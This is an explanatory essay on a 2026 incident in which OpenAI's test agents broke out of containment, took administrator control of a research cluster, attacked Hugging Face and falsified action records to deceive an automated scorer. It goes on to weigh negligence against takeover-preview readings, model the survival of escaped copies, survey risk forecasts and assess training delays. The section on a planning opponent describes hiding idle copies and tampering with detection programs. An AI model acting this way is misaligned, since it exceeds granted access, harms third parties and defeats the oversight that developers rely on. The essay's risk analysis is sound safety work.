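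The attack disproved the idea that scarce hardware protects other companies from a breakout. OpenAI was paying for the chips, and it had launched tens of thousands of agents at once. A swarm that starts with one copy and doubles every three days needs about nine and a half doublings, or about four weeks, to reach 700. The July agents skipped this stage because they only had to recruit others that were already running.

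The absence of independent hosting is mildly reassuring. Agents with administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems had an unusual opportunity to look for model weights, and OpenAI's account of the attack describes no theft of them. But a model running secretly on somebody else's hardware would not appear in its developer's records, so companies are least likely to discover and report this kind of incident.

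If the agents could copy themselves, a delay of months would be much worse than a delay of days. A replicator that doubled every three days would grow by about 60% in the two days that Hugging Face needed, and about 13-fold in the 11 days between the agents' return to the internet and OpenAI's alert. It would run out of vulnerable machines well before three months had passed. Anthropic's delay did little damage because its models weren't replicating.

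The July incident also shows how long an operator can take to switch off its own model. OpenAI stopped the hacking test on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that everything using the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. Nine days is slow for an experimental model with no customers, running on machines that OpenAI controlled, when the company had every reason to hurry. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt tests across the company, which should make the next shutdown faster.

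### The case for negligence

Many security professionals saw ordinary carelessness in these events, and for July they have a strong case. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken administrator control of a shared service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's own report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers get, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but even a tenfold reduction would mean that it had left out known precautions.

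Anthropic's breaches fit this explanation even better, because somebody had left a connection open. Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task, internet access and orders never to give up, so what followed was not very surprising. Schneier asked why the US authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the law against computer hacking, since the Morris worm had also been an escaped experiment.

But negligence explains how the agents got out much better than it explains what they did afterwards. Nobody told them to organise, and their instructions allowed only one way of solving each task. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, yet nearly all of those active at the time joined in. A careless company would have had far less to answer for if its agents had reached the internet but left other people's servers alone.

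The agents also used previously unknown flaws, so OpenAI could not have protected itself just by installing updates promptly. Additional independent barriers might have stopped them. Adding such barriers is standard advice that was available to every company involved. OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That argument may help in court, but it is discouraging evidence about safety, because it means that several rich companies with expert staff did not do what the critics consider basic.

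### The case for a preview

Other people thought the attack resembled a takeover on a small scale. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told an Indian conference in November that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its own computing infrastructure. OpenAI confirms that agents gained administrator control of a research cluster, which it had to rebuild, but "big" is Russell's judgement. In a personal post for Planned Obsolescence, one of the METR and Redwood investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

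Several details support this interpretation. The agents divided up the work, and when the agent that founded the message board neared the end of its run, it passed its notes to a successor with more time left, and the project continued. Agents also found a way to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined contained these false entries. After OpenAI had cleaned up once, the agents' successors found another way out.

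The agents' aims fit this picture much less well. They were trying to pass a test and showed little interest in continuing to run afterwards. Some volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs. They falsified records to deceive an automated scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. When Hugging Face's information turned out to be useless for cheating, the agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work seemed to lose interest in the attack. Some agents that were locked out assumed there was a technical fault and waited. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

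The agents' behaviour looks more like single-minded cheating on a very large scale than a bid for power. An AI that intended to take over would have hidden from people, secured hardware that OpenAI could not withdraw and avoided a noisy attack that was bound to start an investigation. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have caused worse harm in other circumstances, so nobody knows what they would have done if passing the test had required such harm.

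Both explanations can be partly right, but they lead to different expectations. If negligence was the main cause, incidents should become rarer and smaller as companies repair their test environments, even while models improve. The escape of 20 September is early evidence against that, because it happened while OpenAI was strengthening its barriers, although it involved one agent and OpenAI stopped the run. If July was a preview, later incidents should include agents that try to keep themselves running or move onto hardware their developers don't control. The public record of 2026 contains no such case outside experiments researchers set up for the purpose.

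## Whether a single escape could be decisive

None of the known escapes of 2026 left a model running on hardware outside its developer's control, so people could keep trying to end each one until they succeeded. An escape would be decisive if people could never undo it, either because some copies of the AI survived every attempt to remove them or because the AI did irreversible harm before people could stop it. The simple method biologists use to calculate whether a small population survives also works for copies of an AI.

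### How copies spread or die out

Suppose each copy makes b new copies a week on average, and defenders delete each copy at a rate of d per week, so a copy lasts 1/d weeks on average. If b is no larger than d, the copies always die out eventually. If b is larger, their number tends to grow, but they may still die out, because defenders might delete the first copy before it makes another.

Call the chance that one copy and all its descendants die out q. Either defenders delete the copy before it reproduces, which happens with probability d/(b+d), or it makes a second copy first, and then both lines have to die out. So

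q = d/(b+d) + b/(b+d) · q²

When b is larger than d, the solution that applies is q = d/b. If n copies start in unconnected places, they all die out with probability (d/b)^n. The table gives this probability for d = 1.

| Copies at the start | b = 1.1 | b = 1.25 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 80% | 50% |
| 10 | 39% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.007% | almost zero | almost zero |

A single escaped copy will usually die out, even if it reproduces 25% faster than people can delete it. If 100 copies escape before anyone reacts, the chance that they all die out is about one in five billion.

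These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured b or d for an escaped AI. Plausible values of b differ more than a hundredfold. If a replicator on household devices doubled every three days, b would be about 1.6. In Palisade's laboratory, a model copied itself to easy targets about once an hour, a rate that would make b nearly 170.

The formula puts no limit on the number of copies. If the AI can use only K machines, more and more of its attempts to spread will hit machines it already occupies. With N copies running, each makes only b(1 − N/K) new ones a week. Growth stops when this equals d, at

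N = K(1 − d/b)

With b at 1.25 and d at 1, the copies would level off at a fifth of K, the number of machines that the AI can both break into and run on. K is far smaller than the total number of servers with enough memory for a large model, which is roughly one million.

If K is very small, the defenders may eliminate every copy by luck. With 100 machines, there would be around 20 copies, and chance would wipe them out after a little over a year on average. With 1,000 machines, there would be around 200 copies, and this would take hundreds of millions of years. Scarce hardware therefore limits the size of an outbreak, but it won't end one by itself unless almost every suitable machine is out of the AI's reach.

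### Where each objection enters

Most of the objections to the runaway scenario change one of these quantities.

| Objection | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Suitable chips are scarce and cost money | Lowers K, and lowers b because the next host is harder to find |
| Large models are slow and conspicuous to move | Lowers b and raises d |
| Machines run different software | Lowers b, because the AI has to adapt its attack |
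| Defenders repair flaws first | Lowers b and K |
| Defensive AI finds and removes intruders | Raises d |
| The operator can switch the system off | Removes every copy at once in a breakout, but does little after independent hosting |
| AI cannot improve itself without limit | Limits how far b can rise and d can fall over time |
| AI depends on human labour | Raises d only if people withdraw power or maintenance |

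Whether escaped copies survive depends on the ratio of b, the rate at which they replicate, to d, the rate at which they are shut down, so the effects of partial measures multiply. Suppose b is four times d. If scarce hardware and prompt repairs each cut b by 30%, and better detection doubles d, the ratio falls to 0.98 and the copies die out. Without better detection, the ratio would be about 2, as it would with better detection alone. The defences can therefore be sufficient together even if none is sufficient by itself, though this argument fails if they share a weakness.

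### An opponent that plans

The formula assumes that an escaped AI reproduces whenever it can, as a bacterium does, but an AI that plans might choose not to. It could place a few idle copies in different countries, which would keep d close to zero because defenders would have little to notice. It could start spreading once it had better tools, or when people were busy with a war or a blackout. It could also tamper with the programs that look for it. Estimates of b and d based on earlier, clumsier escapes would then be badly wrong.

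The formula can also be too pessimistic. Copies with the same weights tend to behave alike, so a clue that exposes one may expose them all. If defenders have a 10% chance of finding such a clue and acting on it everywhere at once, 100 copies have at least a 10% chance of dying out, compared with one in five billion if their fates were independent. An AI that keeps its copies idle to stay hidden also can't use them to earn money or break into new machines.

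The number of copies is a poor measure of harm. One copy with the right credentials could shut down a power station, while a million copies on TV boxes might do nothing except spread. In *Is AI becoming feral?*, Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez compare escaped AI to goats that people brought to islands, where the animals went wild and destroyed the vegetation. They think early recognition may stop a feral system but offers no guarantee, and that attempts to control it can make it more dangerous.

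### Fifty escapes

Even if each escape is unlikely to end in disaster, the total risk grows with the number of escapes. If each one had a 1% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 50 would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. The 1% is another invented number. Fifty escapes is not far-fetched, since California alleges that OpenAI alone lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, but most of those cases probably could not have ended in disaster.

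The calculation also assumes the risk stays the same from one escape to the next. If people learned enough from each escape to make the next one 10% less dangerous, the total risk over 50 escapes would be just under 10%. If AI improved so quickly that each escape was 5% more dangerous than the last, the total risk would be 88%.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He says the risk depends on how developers build AI and societies govern it, and that the right choices can make it very small. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Amodei is right that the odds aren't fixed, but they could rise or fall. Much of the disagreement about whether one escape could be decisive is about which is more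 likely.

### The first attempt that could succeed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect lessons from earlier escapes to fail on the first AI able to overpower people. They argue that such a system will eventually exist if AI keeps improving. Safety methods will have been tested only on weaker systems, and they will have to work on this one the first time because developers can't learn from a failure they don't survive. The argument doesn't imply that the first escape will be fatal, since the AI that escapes may be too weak to overpower people.

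Yudkowsky compares controlling AI to raising a dragon in a city. Its owners can learn a lot while it is small, but everything they learn must still apply once it is grown and could burn the city down. He thinks slow progress doesn't remove this difficulty, which is the same whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to grow.

He also gives a rough numerical example. Suppose 24 things change between an AI that people could stop and one they couldn't. Developers notice early signs of 12 and foresee six more, which leaves six surprises. If each surprise had a 90% chance of being harmless, all six would be harmless only 53% of the time.

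Other AI safety researchers accept that the first dangerous AI will differ from everything people have tested, but they deny that this makes failure likely. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tested it there, so to show that a safety method will fail, Yudkowsky has to say which difference would break it and why. Christiano has accepted that people must get the first critical attempt right, but he rejects the claim that they can't learn how from earlier failures.

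The strongest difference Yudkowsky can cite is deliberate deception. An AI that behaves well only because it would lose a fight will stop behaving well as soon as it could win, so years of reassuring tests are very weak evidence that it is safe. But if weaker systems fail openly because they are careless or single-minded, as the July agents mostly did, developers can learn from those failures. The 24 changes then matter much less, because more of them would produce early signs.

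### Failures that come early

Narayanan and Kapoor's continuity hypothesis is that dangerous behaviour can be expected to come to light while AI is still too weak to do serious harm, which gives people time to correct it. The hypothesis is part of a wider view. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) sets out that view, comparing AI to electricity and the internet and rejecting the picture of it as a separate species.

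The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that the escapes of 2026 support the hypothesis. The agents were discovered early and were bad at covering their traces, and the public reacted fiercely even though the damage was small.

They are right about the timing and the reaction. The evidence about covering traces is weaker, because OpenAI found little sign that the July agents tried to deceive human reviewers. An agent that isn't hiding from people is easy to catch, so we learn little from catching it about how hard it would be to catch one that is hiding.

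The hypothesis also depends on companies acting on what they learn. Narayanan and Kapoor say that whether companies will do so is an open question and a test of their whole framework. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but won't keep up with better agents unless companies invest in those methods. They also want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do.

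### What companies and governments changed

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's 30 November announcement that Anthropic had moved its next model's pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. The company also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research that would make future models more capable. OpenAI had already paused some of its training, improved its monitoring and withheld its latest model.

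Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei also asked for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and permanent outside evaluators at every frontier company. Under his proposal, the government could block a release or a training run, and companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

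This looks like the correction that Narayanan and Kapoor hoped for, but Amodei wrote that the delay was not a response to any safety or security incident. On his account, it is weak evidence that failures lead companies to change course, although in September he had used the July attack to argue for a slower pace.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, because the company is the only source for both the old and new dates. Anthropic had listed the delay as a risk to investors in October, before its shares began trading on 19 November. It also released new versions of two models that month, so the delay didn't interrupt its sales. On the day of the essay, the shares rose by about 7%, partly because index funds had to buy them. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries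 legal risk. The same complaint applies to the 14-day rule, which exempts safety research and lets Anthropic decide what qualifies.

Governments did less. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* reported that a bipartisan AI safety bill stalled in Washington while states and cities acted on their own. So the changes that most directly affected training were voluntary, and companies could reverse them.

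Both sides can find support in this record. Failures came early and companies responded, as the continuity hypothesis predicts. But the responses mostly addressed problems that people had already seen, and one of OpenAI's agents escaped again in September while the company was strengthening its barriers. Yudkowsky would expect this from people who fix each visible fault and carry on. Testing whether a fix developed for one generation of models still works on the next would provide better evidence. Companies could publish such results, and a method that kept working through several generations would count against his argument, though it could never rule out an AI that was waiting to act.

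### How likely people think it is

Christiano opened his November lectures by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about 50%. He hopes the real figure is much lower, but thinks the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

In an interview published the same month (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if nobody slows down. If the whole 10% came from superintelligence, these figures would imply roughly a 30% chance that people lose control of it once it exists.

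His main reason is the speed of progress. He cites METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled, and a burst of mathematical results in October. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argues that AI helped mathematics advance more in that month than in the previous decade, and asks what would happen if the same occurred in AI research. He also thinks that current training produces models that pursue high scores and sometimes cheat to get them, and that none of the available fixes is reliable yet. But his numbers are one well-informed person's opinion, since he says that no quantitative model produces them and that history offers no set of similar cases to count.

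Other estimates are hard to compare because they concern different events. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. In *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, Shapira interviews the entrepreneur Craig Kaplan, who puts his "P(Doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, at 10%. In another of Shapira's debates, the economist Noah Smith put his at 0.1%. Two people who give the same number may expect very different outcomes, since a takeover could leave most people alive and a catastrophe might not involve a takeover.

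Disagreement about the speed of AI progress explains part of the spread in takeover forecasts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They agree that either figure is high enough to require a serious plan. Takeover forecasts differ by far more than a factor of two or three, so most of the spread must come from what people expect such an AI to do.

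Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and four colleagues, including the computer scientist Julian Togelius, argue in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (2026) that any rational estimate of P(Doom) should be "minuscule". They say nobody knows how to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, so forecasters have to assume that AI will work it out by itself. They see no evidence that this is even remotely likely. Progress could stall on chips, data, training methods or a scientific idea that nobody has had yet. Like Misra, they see the July attack as cheating on a test rather than rebellion, and they hold OpenAI fully responsible.

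Their account of July is close to what investigators found, but their conclusion about probability is much weaker. A list of possible obstacles shows that the forecast is uncertain, as they acknowledge, but uncertainty is a reason to avoid probabilities near zero as well as those near one. They published on 4 November, a day before METR reported that AI was probably responsible for most of Anthropic's speed-up. Their argument also depends on general intelligence, so it doesn't apply to a destructive botnet.

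The International AI Safety Report 2026 is more cautious than either side. It found that AI abilities were still below the level needed for loss of control, but it predates that summer's escapes.

### What a delay is worth

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes three abilities that make AI development safer: building new systems safely, judging how risky they are, and holding development back when necessary. Holding back gives people time, and the value of that time depends on how they use it.

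In the spread model, ten escaped copies with b at 1.25 and d at 1 have an 11% chance of all dying out. If the escape happens six weeks later, and defenders have raised d by 2% in each of those weeks (an invented rate), that chance rises to about 35%. After 12 weeks of such work, d is larger than b and the copies are certain to die out.

If defenders do nothing with the six weeks, the same ten copies escape later and still have an 11% chance of dying out. Defenders may even be slightly worse off, because at recent growth rates the world would have about a tenth more AI compute for the copies to use, and open-weight models would have had six more weeks to improve. People would still have gained six weeks of normal life, which is worth having.

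Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, uses a model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) to estimate that postponing one Anthropic pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He suspects that this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four.

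The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require would delay those milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months. This assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. All of these figures are medians with wide ranges.

Lifland's figure of two or three days doesn't measure whether Anthropic's six-week delay achieved its stated purpose, which was to protect the company's weights and improve alignment. If the company did make its weights much harder to steal, the delay was useful even though dangerous AI will arrive almost as soon as it would have otherwise. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial sacrifice, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

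Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets from theft. thezvi agrees that theft would make a pause much less useful, though he thinks people worry too much about rivals simply catching up during one.

Improving monitoring or clearing a backlog of repairs might take months, but some problems need far more time than a company can gain alone. Lifland thinks making the risk from superintelligence very small would take many years, longer than the United States' lead over China. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

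A long pause might also be hard to end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that rapid progress depends on the momentum of investment, which a pause would destroy, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) considers it very unlikely that people would forget such a valuable technology. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. The investment argument is a reasonable objection to stopping for years, but a weak one to Anthropic's six weeks, which investors evidently tolerated.

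The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. One objection in the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil was that if companies paused now, people still wouldn't understand what was at stake. A later delay might win more support, and researchers could use it to study more capable systems and get more help from them. One of Yudkowsky's critics estimated that three years with AI at roughly human level, before anything much stronger arrived, would make a takeover about three times less likely. By Lifland's figures, the 60-to-90-day rule would add very roughly one and a half to three months between full automation of AI research and AI that can do nearly all office work. People would have to know by then which of their AI systems they could trust to help.
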